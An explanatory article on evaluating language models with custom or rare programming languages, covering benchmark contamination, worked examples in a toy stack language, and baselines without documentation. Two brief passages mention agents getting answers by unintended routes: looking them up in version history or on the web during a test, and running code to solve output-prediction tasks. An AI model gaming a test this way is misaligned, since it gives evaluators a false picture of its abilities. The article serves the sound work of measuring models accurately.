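# Testing language models with custom programming languages

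## How a custom-language test works

A custom-language test measures how well a language model can program in a language that was rare or absent in its training data. The tester usually puts the language's documentation and a programming problem in the prompt, then runs the program the model writes. Ordinary coding tests mostly use Python and a few other popular languages, so a high score may come partly from problems and solutions that were in the training data. A memorised Python solution is no use in a language with different instructions, so the model has to work from the rules in the prompt.

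Scores on these tests vary widely. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 problems to solve in Whitespace, a language whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and they solved none. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) introduced a new language for transforming tables, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 95.8%. Both languages were unfamiliar to the models, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the gap.

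### What a model brings from training

A language model gets its knowledge in two stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. The model's task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in texts that include a great deal of program code. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for use. For programming, developers can have software check the model's code and reward the model when the code works.

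A model's weights stay fixed after training, and a prompt doesn't change them. The model can still use facts that appear only in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A test that includes the language's documentation in the prompt relies on this ability. The model produces its answer token by token, often after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Its priors, meaning its expectations from training, also influence its answer. For example, it expects + to mean addition, so documentation that gives + another meaning has to override that prior.

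How well a model writes code in a language depends heavily on how much of that language was in its training data. On one hard set of coding problems in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), four models solved roughly 59 to 89% in "high-resource" languages such as Python and Java, 27 to 84% in "low-resource" languages, and 0 to 1% in "no-resource" languages. Testers usually supply documentation, partly because a model cannot predict the keywords of a language that was absent from its training data.

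Contamination is the presence in training data of test questions, their answers or close copies of them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand, so the score does not distinguish them. Rewording the questions gives little protection. The paper cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of the much stronger GPT-4. The paper also counts a subtler case as contamination, where no test item has leaked but items with the same pattern are so common in training data that the model can skip the reasoning. Inventing a language does not prevent this, because a tester may still ask for a program that computes the factorial of n, a standard exercise in programming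 courses.

Data is out-of-distribution when it differs from a model's training data, but the term is of little use unless someone specifies how the data differs. Researchers can do this exactly for a small model. One experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, so any misspelt word was new to the model. Large commercial models are trained on far too much text for researchers to be that certain about what is new to them. Even when researchers deliberately restrict the training data, it can include material they meant to leave out. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) trained models on Python, Java and JavaScript files and found that they could also write some working PHP and Ruby. They think this is probably because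 pieces of one language appear in another's files, in comments or quoted strings.

### One test from start to finish

Every programming language has a syntax, which settles what counts as a program, and a semantics, which settles what a program does. A specification states both. The toy language below is invented here for illustration. It works on a stack, a pile of numbers that instructions can change only at the top, and it has five instructions:

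- `PUSH n` puts the whole number n on top of the stack.
- `DUP` puts a second copy of the top number on the stack.
- `ADD` removes the top two numbers and puts their sum on the stack.
- `MUL` removes the top two numbers and puts their product on the stack.
- `PRINT` removes the top number and outputs it.

Each line of a program holds one instruction. `PUSH` must have exactly one number after it, and the other four instructions have nothing after them. The last rule in the specification is that the program stops with an error if an instruction needs more numbers than the stack holds.

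An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language. *A Virtual Machine*, a chapter of the textbook *Crafting Interpreters*, describes one whose main loop reads an instruction, identifies it, runs the code that implements it, and repeats. A loop like this runs a six-line program in the toy language as follows.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top at the right) | Output |
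|---|---|---|
| `PUSH 3` | 3 | |
| `DUP` | 3, 3 | |
| `MUL` | 9 | |
| `PUSH 1` | 9, 1 | |
| `ADD` | 10 | |
| `PRINT` | empty | 10 |

The tester gives a model the specification and a task: "The stack starts with one number, n. Print n² + 1." Suppose the model answers with `DUP`, `MUL`, `PUSH 1`, `ADD`, `PRINT`. Each test case pairs an input with the correct output, such as 3 with 10. For each case, the test software adds a line such as `PUSH 3` to the start of the model's program to put the input on the stack, runs the result in the interpreter, and compares the output with the correct one. The table shows the run for n = 3, where the program prints 10 and passes.

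A program can pass a single test case and still be wrong. A model that confused two instructions might send `DUP`, `ADD`, `PUSH 1`, `ADD`, `PRINT`, which computes 2n + 1. This program prints the correct outputs for n = 0 and n = 2, which are 1 and 5, but for n = 3 it prints 7 instead of 10. The program `PUSH 10`, `PRINT` passes the n = 3 case without calculating anything, so testers vary the inputs and keep the expected outputs from the model.

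Other mistakes cause an error before the comparison. `ADD 1` looks reasonable to anyone who has used a different machine-like language, but here it is a syntax error, so the interpreter rejects the program. If the program leaves out the `DUP`, every line is legal, but the run stops with an error because `MUL` needs two numbers and only one is available.

Testers run the program instead of comparing its text with a reference solution because many different programs can be correct. For example, replacing `PUSH 1` with `PUSH 1`, `DUP`, `MUL` doesn't change the result, since one times one is one. Athiwaratkun and colleagues describe both grading methods. A text comparison scores the overlap with a reference solution and can penalise a correct program for looking different, while execution accepts any program that behaves correctly on the test cases. Researchers have widely adopted execution.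 Because the interpreter then determines the grade, whoever builds the language has to make sure it matches the specification. If it doesn't, a model that followed the specification faithfully is marked wrong where the two disagree.

Real tests follow the same loop with longer documents and harder problems. Sharma and Chopra run each program on six test cases left out of the prompt and compare its output with the expected output byte for byte. They count a problem as solved only if all six match. Al Mazrouei teaches the model the language with a guide of about 100 lines.

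### Writing a program and predicting what one does

In the test above, the model has to write a program, but in much of the research it receives a finished program and has to state what that program does. In the toy language, the prompt would contain the specification and the six lines from the table, and the correct answer would be 10.

*CRUXEval* (2024) made prediction a separate test, using short Python functions. The model must either predict a function's result from its input (output prediction) or find an input that produces a given result (input prediction). For the n² + 1 program and the result 10, either 3 or −3 is correct. Later tests may also require the model to give the values in memory partway through a run (9 on the toy stack, after `MUL`). In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and Srinivasa (2026) give the model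 a language's formal rules and ask whether a program is valid under them and, if not, which rule it violates.

To write a program, a model has to find a method and then express it in the language, so a failure may come from either step. Predicting a program's output is a narrower task because the program already contains the method. The model only has to apply the language's rules correctly, one instruction after another.

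Predicting a program's output can be hard even in languages the model knows well. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from Python and C++ programs and barred the models from running code. One program loops over a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running count. It loops five times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one, for which the correct answer is 251502. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, correctly predicted 93.0% of outputs on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. Longer inputs also bring bigger numbers and different paths through the code, so length alone may not account for the drop. For the values of variables in the middle of a loop, the same setting was right 65.5% of the time. With minimal reasoning, the same model got 46.2% of its completed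 answers right on the short runs.

A model that gets better at predicting program output does not automatically get better at other programming work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model in which developers added step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training data. Output prediction on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4% after further training.

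Prediction also has a practical weakness, because it tests reasoning only when the model cannot run the program. An agent, a model that works in repeated steps with tools such as files and an interpreter, can run the code and copy the result. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), an agent using the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each in five minutes or less. An interpreter helps less directly when the agent has to write a program. It can show that the program prints 7 instead of 10, but the agent still has to find the fix.

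### Four kinds of language

Testers get their unfamiliar languages in four ways, and the choice affects what they can conclude from a score.

**Languages built for the test** give the tester the most control. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a private language of 22 characters, ten of them digits, whose rules its designer has never published. Secrecy keeps the language out of training data, and the designer can decide which features a problem requires. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the language is fair or how closely it resembles a public one. Inventing a language doesn't guarantee that it differs much from existing ones. The toy language above would be a poor choice for a serious test, since Forth, a stack language from around 1970, has a `DUP` that does the same thing.

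**Altered languages** change a few rules of a language the model knows. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PLSemanticsBench, a test built on a small version of C. In one variant, the symbols + and − swap meanings. This allows a clean comparison because the tester can give the model the same program under the old and new rules, changing nothing else. If `ADD` and `MUL` swap meanings in the toy language, the six-line program prints 6. A model that answers 10 has probably relied on the instructions' names and ignored the specification. However, the model has to suppress a habit as well as learn a rule, which a wholly new language might not require.

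**Esoteric languages** are public programming languages designed to be strange, often for fun. The best known is Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands for moving along a tape of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. Interpreters and documentation already exist, so anyone can repeat the test, and in principle Brainfuck can express any computation that Python can. Sharma and Chopra add that developers have little reason to train models on these languages because they have almost no commercial value. But models may still have seen public code in them during training. Brown University's *Esolangs*, a course assignment that asks students to get a model to write an esoteric language, advises against Brainfuck because so much code for it is already available. Brainfuck is also laborious even for people who know it perfectly, so a low score may reflect that difficulty as much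 as any lack of familiarity.

**New languages made for real work** avoid the deliberate awkwardness. Cangjie, a general-purpose language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS, was first released on 21 June 2024. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose it for their test, Cangjie-bench, because so little public Cangjie code exists. The language has official documentation and a working compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), and the results matter to people who have to write in it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who made a separate Cangjie test, point out in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* that Cangjie handles the same everyday problems as Python, so a tester can change the language while keeping the subject matter constant. When a model fails in a specialised language such as Verilog, which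 engineers use to describe hardware, the cause may be that it knows too little about hardware. Cangjie will become less unfamiliar to later models, because developers keep publishing code that those models can train on.

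## Why researchers test in a new language: contamination and control

Inventing a language, documenting it and writing an interpreter take much more work than collecting Python problems. Researchers do this extra work mainly because contamination has made high scores on Python problems hard to interpret.

Contamination can raise a model's score in three ways. The training data may contain the exact problem and its answer. It may contain a close variant with the same solution but different wording. Or it may contain neither, but so much similar code that the model can solve the problem mostly by repeating familiar patterns. Most remedies address only one of these.

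### Exact copies: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that developers used for a year and a half as a standard measure of new models. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The human programmer's fix is also public, so it can end up in training data along with the bug report.

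OpenAI abandoned its own test set, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for leaks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

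OpenAI gave examples of such cases, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common they are. Human experts showed each model the bug report one piece at a time, without the project's code, and checked whether the model produced details they had not yet revealed. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or the hidden tests. Some of the weaker cases may be guesswork, because a bug report often hints at which file is at fault. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also for up to 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark.

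To see how much the scores depend on memory, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, all without changing what the software does. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, though the largest drop came from a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names accounted for most of the loss, while rewording the bug reports alone made almost no difference. Agents also took longer to navigate the disguised projects. On one bug, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

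Strange names might make a project harder to read, whether or not the model remembers it. The researchers checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but only weakly, because a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks.

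*BenchChecker* (2026) takes the simpler approach of removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the scores. The ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their score. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test in several other programming languages, the loss was up to 55.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by over 20% on tasks in the one-to-four-hour category and by less than 10% on shorter ones, so memory seems to help most on harder tasks.

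OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model trained on the original fix can supply the expected name. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

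The company recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, mostly for the same kinds of reasons as in the `get_annotation` example. Replacing leaked tests does not help much if the new ones mark correct answers wrong.

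### Close variants

Developers try to filter test problems out of their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that such filters miss because they look different from a test problem, but that still teach its solution. One problem in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list (turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]). The training data contained a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

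They found at least one such variant for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site. These are minimum figures, because the search covered all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data. They also tried filtering methods that several AI companies have described, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the variants.

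To measure how variants affect scores, researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the MBPP problems and tested it on the originals of both halves. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.1% on the half with variants in the training data, and to 53.6% on the other half. Training on exact copies instead raised the first half to 63.0% but the second only to 48.8%. A company could therefore remove every variant of a particular problem from its training data and still get a higher score on that problem, because variants of other problems in the benchmark remained.

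It is debatable how much of this is contamination. On a set of mystery puzzles, training on variants raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the score on a related test stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Training on the MBPP variants, however, also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Some of that gain may be real skill at short Python exercises rather than contamination.

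### Practised patterns

Even if a model's training data contains no copy or variant of a problem, the model can do well on it when the usual way of writing such programs is close to a solution. Testers check for this by changing a familiar problem so that the usual program no longer works.

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a model to alter contest problems on a large scale. A standard exercise is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers you can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 2, 2, 3 the answer is 2. One altered version allows equal numbers, which makes the answer 3 and changes a single comparison in the program from > to ≥. Other alterations changed only the story around a problem, increased the size of the input, or merged two problems into one.

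Scores fell by 31.2% on average. Some models did well with a new story, but all of them did much worse when the logic changed. Many of the failed programs followed the logic of the original problem. One original problem gave a list of at most 13 numbers, few enough to try every combination. The new version allowed 200, and some models still wrote programs that tried every combination, which no computer could finish.

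The 31.2% does not measure habit alone, because larger inputs and merged problems are also harder. A similar doubt applies to *The Imitation Game* (2026), which found that a model reasoning about contest problems turned to writing code far more often on difficult ones, in nearly half of all cases. The paper interprets this as a retreat to memorised contest patterns, but writing code is also a sensible way to organise a hard calculation.

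Some of these habits come from the language itself. The programs that tried every combination often used `itertools.combinations`, a Python function that generates them in one line. In a custom language without that function, the model has to write the procedure itself, which may lead it to take the running time into account.

### What the other remedies close

Inventing a language is an unusual response to contamination. Researchers more commonly use problems newer than the model, keep the test private, or rewrite existing problems. The table compares these methods with inventing a language.

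| Remedy | Exact copies | Close variants | Practised patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems newer than the model | Closed until a later model trains on them | Open | Open |
| Private problems | Closed while they stay private | Open | Open |
| New wording or names | Weakened | Open | Sometimes exposed |
| New rules for the problem | Closed | Weakened | Exposed when a model solves the old problem |
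| New programming language | Stored code no longer works, but its method may | Same as for exact copies | Closed for habits of the old language, open for general ones |

LiveCodeBench, the best-known source of new problems, collects them from contest sites and records the date of each contest. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can have trained on a problem's solution only if the contest took place before the model's training cutoff. A lower score on problems from after the cutoff is therefore a sign of contamination. However, the cutoff dates that developers give are accurate only to about a month.

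The absence of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff does not rule out contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) used o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a decline after their cutoffs. The solutions stayed the same, but the decline disappeared. A tester who saw only the reworded problems would find no sign of contamination when comparing scores before and after the cutoff, even though the same models had shown one on the originals.

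New problems also don't protect against variants and patterns, because contest writers keep using the same algorithms. Private problems have the same weakness. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set rules out only direct copies in the training data. The questions may still be based on public material that the model has read, and they may follow a common template. Keeping a test private during training also doesn't stop an agent from finding an answer during the test, for example in a project's version history or on the web.

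Some developers keep the old test but drop problems that a model may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This helps with exact copies in the training data, to the extent that the screen catches them.

When testers rewrite existing problems, the useful result is the gap between a model's scores on the original and altered versions. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing both scores and choosing the alterations before testing. Rewording alone helps only a little against contamination, since a reworded problem is still a close variant of the original. Changing the rules helps more, but the tester then has to show that the new problem is no harder than the old one.

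### What a new language removes and what it leaves

A model can't reuse a memorized Python program as it is in a new language, but it may still remember how the program works. This matters because many custom-language tests reuse familiar problems. Sharma and Chopra include a factorial, a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet) and the Josephus problem, a textbook puzzle about removing people from a circle. The best models solved all 80 of their problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, in Befunge-98, whose programs lie on a two-dimensional grid. The model needed feedback from the interpreter to reach that score.

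The models had shown in Python that they knew the methods for these familiar problems, so their low scores in the new language came from difficulty expressing those methods in it. A high score is harder to interpret when the problems are familiar, because the model may have remembered a Python solution and translated it.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues measured how much a known solution can help by giving their models maths problems to solve in Java, with and without a Python solution in the prompt. Their largest multi-language model solved 18% of the problems without the Python solution and 96% with it, where a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. Recalling a solution is less reliable than reading one in the prompt, but the result suggests that translating a solution is fairly easy for a model once the method is available.

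Translating a known solution into another language is easy only for a model that knows the target language. A model trained on Java alone improved from 20% to 36% on basic Java exercises when it was shown Python solutions. When it was shown Java solutions and asked to write Python, it still did badly, because it could barely write Python. In a custom-language test, the model has to rely on the documentation for its knowledge of the language, so the test can still be demanding when the problems are old.

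The same researchers also made problems easy to translate, using software that converts a Python problem's description and test cases into another language by fixed rules. The software does not need to translate the solution, because any program that passes the tests counts as correct. They used it to produce versions of MBPP in more than ten languages.

In 2022 they proposed a custom-language test. Their models could write some PHP and Ruby, probably because of stray snippets in the training files, but the researchers thought the models might also be generalising to new languages. To find out, they suggested designing a language that appears in no training data, converting their problems into it and testing existing models.

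They immediately objected to their own idea because any new language would probably resemble old ones in its conditions, loops, variable declarations, lists and dictionaries. A model could succeed by reusing what it knew about those parts, so even a new language would leave the line between true generalisation and reuse "somewhat unclear".

The objection that models reuse what they know of existing languages is sound, but the test is still useful. A person learning a fourth programming language also relies on what they learned about loops in the first three, and this is a legitimate part of learning. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned everything from the documentation. Testers can find out how much it already knew by running the same tasks without the documentation. They can also design a language with fewer familiar parts, though this may make it harder for everyone.

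### Reasons besides contamination

A custom language lets the tester change a single rule and keep the others fixed, which would be useful even if the training data were uncontaminated. PLSemanticsBench, for example, swaps + and −. Switching from Python to Ruby changes hundreds of rules at once, as well as how much code in the language the model has seen.

If a language is small enough, researchers can also control what a model is trained on. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen's *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a language for arithmetic formulas with a single variable x, four basic operations and five functions such as sine and square root. The researchers listed every program with up to six operations, which came to millions, and trained their own models on selected parts of the list. Each model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to produce a formula that fitted them.

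The researchers had the whole list, so they could calculate how far each test program was from the training programs. They used two distances, one based on how a formula is built and the other on the shape of its graph. For example, the formulas x + x and x + x + x − x differ in structure but have the same graph. Performance fell by more than 30% when the models had to write formulas with structures outside the range of their training data.

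Voigt and colleagues point out that newly published contest problems cannot support this kind of measurement, because a tester may know that a problem is new without knowing how different it is from what the model has seen. Their own results are more precise, but they come from models trained only on arithmetic. Someone who tests a commercial model in a custom language controls the test but still cannot inspect the model's training data.

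Custom languages also make correct answers easier to obtain. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified came from real projects, whose programmers had written them to check one particular fix. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the tasks it audited had tests that required unstated details of that fix, and 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't mention. Zheng and colleagues had no existing solutions to their altered contest questions, so they had models write slow but simple solutions to check small inputs, then used a majority vote among faster programs for large ones. On problems with known answers, this method produced correct test cases 94.5% of the time.

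With a custom language, the interpreter defines what every program does. If the model has to predict what a program prints, the tester can run the program to get the exact answer. If the model has to write the program, the tester needs one correct reference program, which can then produce the expected output for any number of inputs. The task is still unfair if its description leaves out a requirement, just as it would be in Python.

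The remaining reason is practical: programmers at a company with a private in-house language need a model that can learn it from a manual and some examples, and a custom-language test measures that ability directly. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that contamination may not matter, because developers might put every common task into the training data, and then it would hardly matter whether models could handle new ones. That may be good enough for someone who writes ordinary Python, but it doesn't help the company, because outside developers cannot train on code they have never seen.

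There is some evidence that including a few examples in the prompt helps. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues added three solved problems, their models made fewer syntax and compilation errors in languages outside their training set, while error rates in familiar languages barely changed. Part of the benefit came from showing the model which language to use. Without examples, a model sometimes continued a Ruby function in Python, because the opening line can look much the same in both. A company's language would be harder for a model than most test languages, because it usually comes with large libraries, years of existing code and a set of rules.

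## Checking that a language is new to the model

A custom language protects a test from contamination only if the model hasn't already learned it. Since testers usually can't inspect the training data, they rely on indirect evidence: when the language came out, how much public code exists in it, whether anyone outside the project has seen it, and how well the model does without the documentation.

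### Dates, code counts and secrecy

The simplest check compares the language's release date with the model's training cutoff. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* uses two recent languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam's first stable version came out on 4 March 2024 and MoonBit's compiler on 18 December 2024. The latest known cutoff among the six models was March 2024. But people often use a language before its first stable version, and GitHub already had 560 Gleam projects and 7 MoonBit projects before March 2024. Two of the models have no published cutoff, so the check doesn't work for them.

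Counts of public code show how rare a language is. In July 2025 GitHub had 400 MoonBit projects and 2,900 Gleam projects, compared with 22,200 for Racket, the rarest of the study's "low-resource" languages, and 21.5 million for Python. Sharma and Chopra similarly argue that their esoteric languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. A language with a low count may still appear in the model's training data. The counts also leave out manuals, tutorials and forum posts, which can teach a language as well as code can.

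Testers can also search public text for traces of their material. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented language rules, used the search tool InfiniGram to look for pieces of those rules in several popular training collections. It also measured the number of characters per token in correct answers. Common character sequences usually get their own token, so unusual text splits into more and shorter tokens. Neither check covers a commercial model's private data, and the paper says that full assurance might require a custom-made model.

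Researchers can also ask the model to reproduce the material, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of coding agents, measured how often models could write pieces of its benchmark code almost word for word. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of them. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced between 1.7% and 9.7%, but they did about as well (1.5% to 9.0%) on code that programmers had added to the same projects after the models' training cutoffs. Models can reproduce some predictable code without having seen it, so a match is hard to interpret without a comparison with newer code. A failure to reproduce the material is also weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

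Keeping the language private works only until someone publishes it or sends it to a company that may train on it.

### What a model can do without the documentation

The no-documentation baseline is the model's score on the same tasks without the specification, example programs, or access to the interpreter, since error messages can reveal the rules. If the language has a public name, the prompt still has to include it. Otherwise even a model trained on the language could fail because the prompt doesn't identify it, so a score of zero would be weak evidence that the language is new to the model.

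Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *CL-bench* on invented or obscure material, including new programming languages, fictional legal systems and product manuals. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with the material in the prompt, and 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks without it. The model therefore needed the material for almost all the tasks it could solve.

A model with a baseline near zero may still know something about the language. CL-bench tasks have 16.6 grading criteria on average, and an answer that misses any one scores zero, so partial knowledge may not show up. Programming tests have the same problem when a single syntax error fails the whole program. A model might also remember too little of a language to write it unaided, but enough to learn it faster from the documentation. Some of its later score would then come from training, even though its baseline was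 zero.

A score of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer tasks. If a model has a probability p of solving each task, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model that scores zero could therefore still have a true success rate of up to 3.3% if there were 89 tasks, or up to 12.7% if there were 22.

A model that scores above zero may have seen the language, or it may have guessed correctly from similar ones. The models tested on Gleam and MoonBit scored between 0% and 20% without documentation, averaging 9%. One easy task is to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt supplies the first line of the function, `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`, and the model only has to add `return l * l * l;`. That line would also work in Java or Rust, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model has seen MoonBit. On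 the hard tasks mentioned earlier, where guessing helps less, the models failed almost completely. Most of the failures were syntax errors, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's.

To tell whether a model has seen a language before or is guessing from similar ones, a tester can look at what its correct programs contain. A keyword or rule that no other language shares is hard to guess, so a model that uses it correctly without documentation has probably seen it before. A language may also be new to one model and partly familiar to another. In the Cangjie test by Shen and colleagues, three models scored 3.23%, 7.74% and 45.16% on the same code-writing tasks without documentation.

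### FORM, an old language that looked unseen

FORM is a language for symbolic algebra, which means rearranging formulas rather than calculating numbers. Particle physicists use it for expressions with millions or billions of terms. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, September 2026) tested several open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on FORM, with and without a short syntax guide.

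Without the guide, no model wrote a valid program on Instruct-100, a set of 100 plain-English instructions, even though any program that ran without an error counted as valid, whatever it computed. The four models tested without the guide on Tutorial-44, a set of 44 tasks from a FORM textbook, also scored zero.

The third set, Open-32, has 32 harder tasks with several steps, and a language model grades the answers against a list of requirements. Without the guide, GLM-5.3 scored 46.9%, GLM-5.2 scored 40.6% and DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 37.5%. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4, scored 12.5% and 6.2%.

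These scores could have come from lenient grading, so Chargeishvili also ran a stricter check on the 22 tasks with only one correct result. FORM itself subtracted the model's result from the reference result, and the model passed only if the difference was zero. The three strongest models each solved seven to nine of these tasks without the guide.

| Model | Graded score without guide | Graded score with guide | Exact solutions without guide | Exact solutions with guide |
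|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.9% | 65.6% | 7 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.6% | 31.2% | 8 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 37.5% | 53.1% | 9 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

Chargeishvili attributes the contrast to differences between the tasks. The Open-32 problems are self-contained and resemble symbolic programming in general, whereas the other two sets depend on idioms specific to FORM. One such idiom is the question mark in `id f(x?,y?) = g(x,y)`, which makes FORM replace f with g whatever f's arguments are. A model that has learned algebra systems in general may know what such a replacement should do but not how to write it in FORM.

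This explains why Open-32 was easier, but not how the models could write FORM at all. Even a simple FORM program declares its symbols, defines an expression with a statement such as `Local E = ...`, and ends with `.end`. A programmer who knew only Python would be unlikely to guess that combination. Unless the task descriptions revealed the syntax, the models probably learned some of it in training. The training data could easily have included FORM, which first came out in 1989 and has been open source since 2000, according to Chargeishvili's *Introduction to FORM* (2025).

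Chargeishvili concludes that FORM appears "negligibly" in the training data. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that the models had never seen the language. A tester who had run only Instruct-100 would have seen a score of zero and no sign that the models might already know some FORM. It is safer to name the models and the tasks, for example by saying that none of the tested models could write a working program for Instruct-100 without the guide. That claim doesn't cover the leading commercial models, which Chargeishvili didn't test because of the cost and because companies change them without notice.

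The baseline also affects how to interpret scores with the guide. On Instruct-100, GLM-5.3 went from no working programs without the guide to 65% with it, so the guide was essential. On Open-32, it solved 13 of the 22 strictly checked tasks with the guide and seven without it. Treating all 13 as evidence of learning from documentation would roughly double the apparent effect. Even the six-task difference is uncertain with so few tasks, and GLM-5.2's graded score fell when it had the guide.

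### How a language stops being new

Chargeishvili has published the whole benchmark, including its 840 tasks, reference solutions and the models' results. Other researchers can now repeat the work, but developers can also include the solutions in training data. This is true of any custom language once its designer publishes the specification and tasks, even if the language was new when first tested.

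Developers with a working interpreter can teach a model a language that has few published programs, because they can make their own training data. Chargeishvili had DeepSeek-V4 Flash write about 10,000 FORM programs, ran them, and kept those that worked and passed further checks. Together with tutorial programs and questions about the language, these made a set of 4,633 training examples. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote no valid programs on an early version of Instruct-100. After training on 1,158 of the examples, it wrote programs that ran for 76.2% of the tasks. Training on the full set took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

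A language can also leak before anyone publishes it, when researchers send test material to a commercial model and the company later trains on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this "indirect data leaking." Custom-language tests are especially exposed because each prompt usually contains the language's full documentation and a task. If the model receives feedback from an interpreter, the conversation may also contain a corrected solution.

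Whether a company trains on the test data that researchers send to its models depends on its terms, which can differ between its products. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI had promised not to train on data from certain API calls from 1 March 2023. The promise didn't cover earlier data or anything typed into ChatGPT. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid the problem. Others need to check the terms before the first test and repeat the baseline when a new version of the model comes out. *TRUCE* (2024) similarly notes that contamination checks may clear the original model but don't account for later updates.

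### Held-back tasks, marker strings and generated languages

The easiest precaution is to publish the language and some example tasks but keep the scored tasks private. This protects the answers but doesn't keep the language new, since a later model can still learn the syntax from the public specification and practise on the examples.

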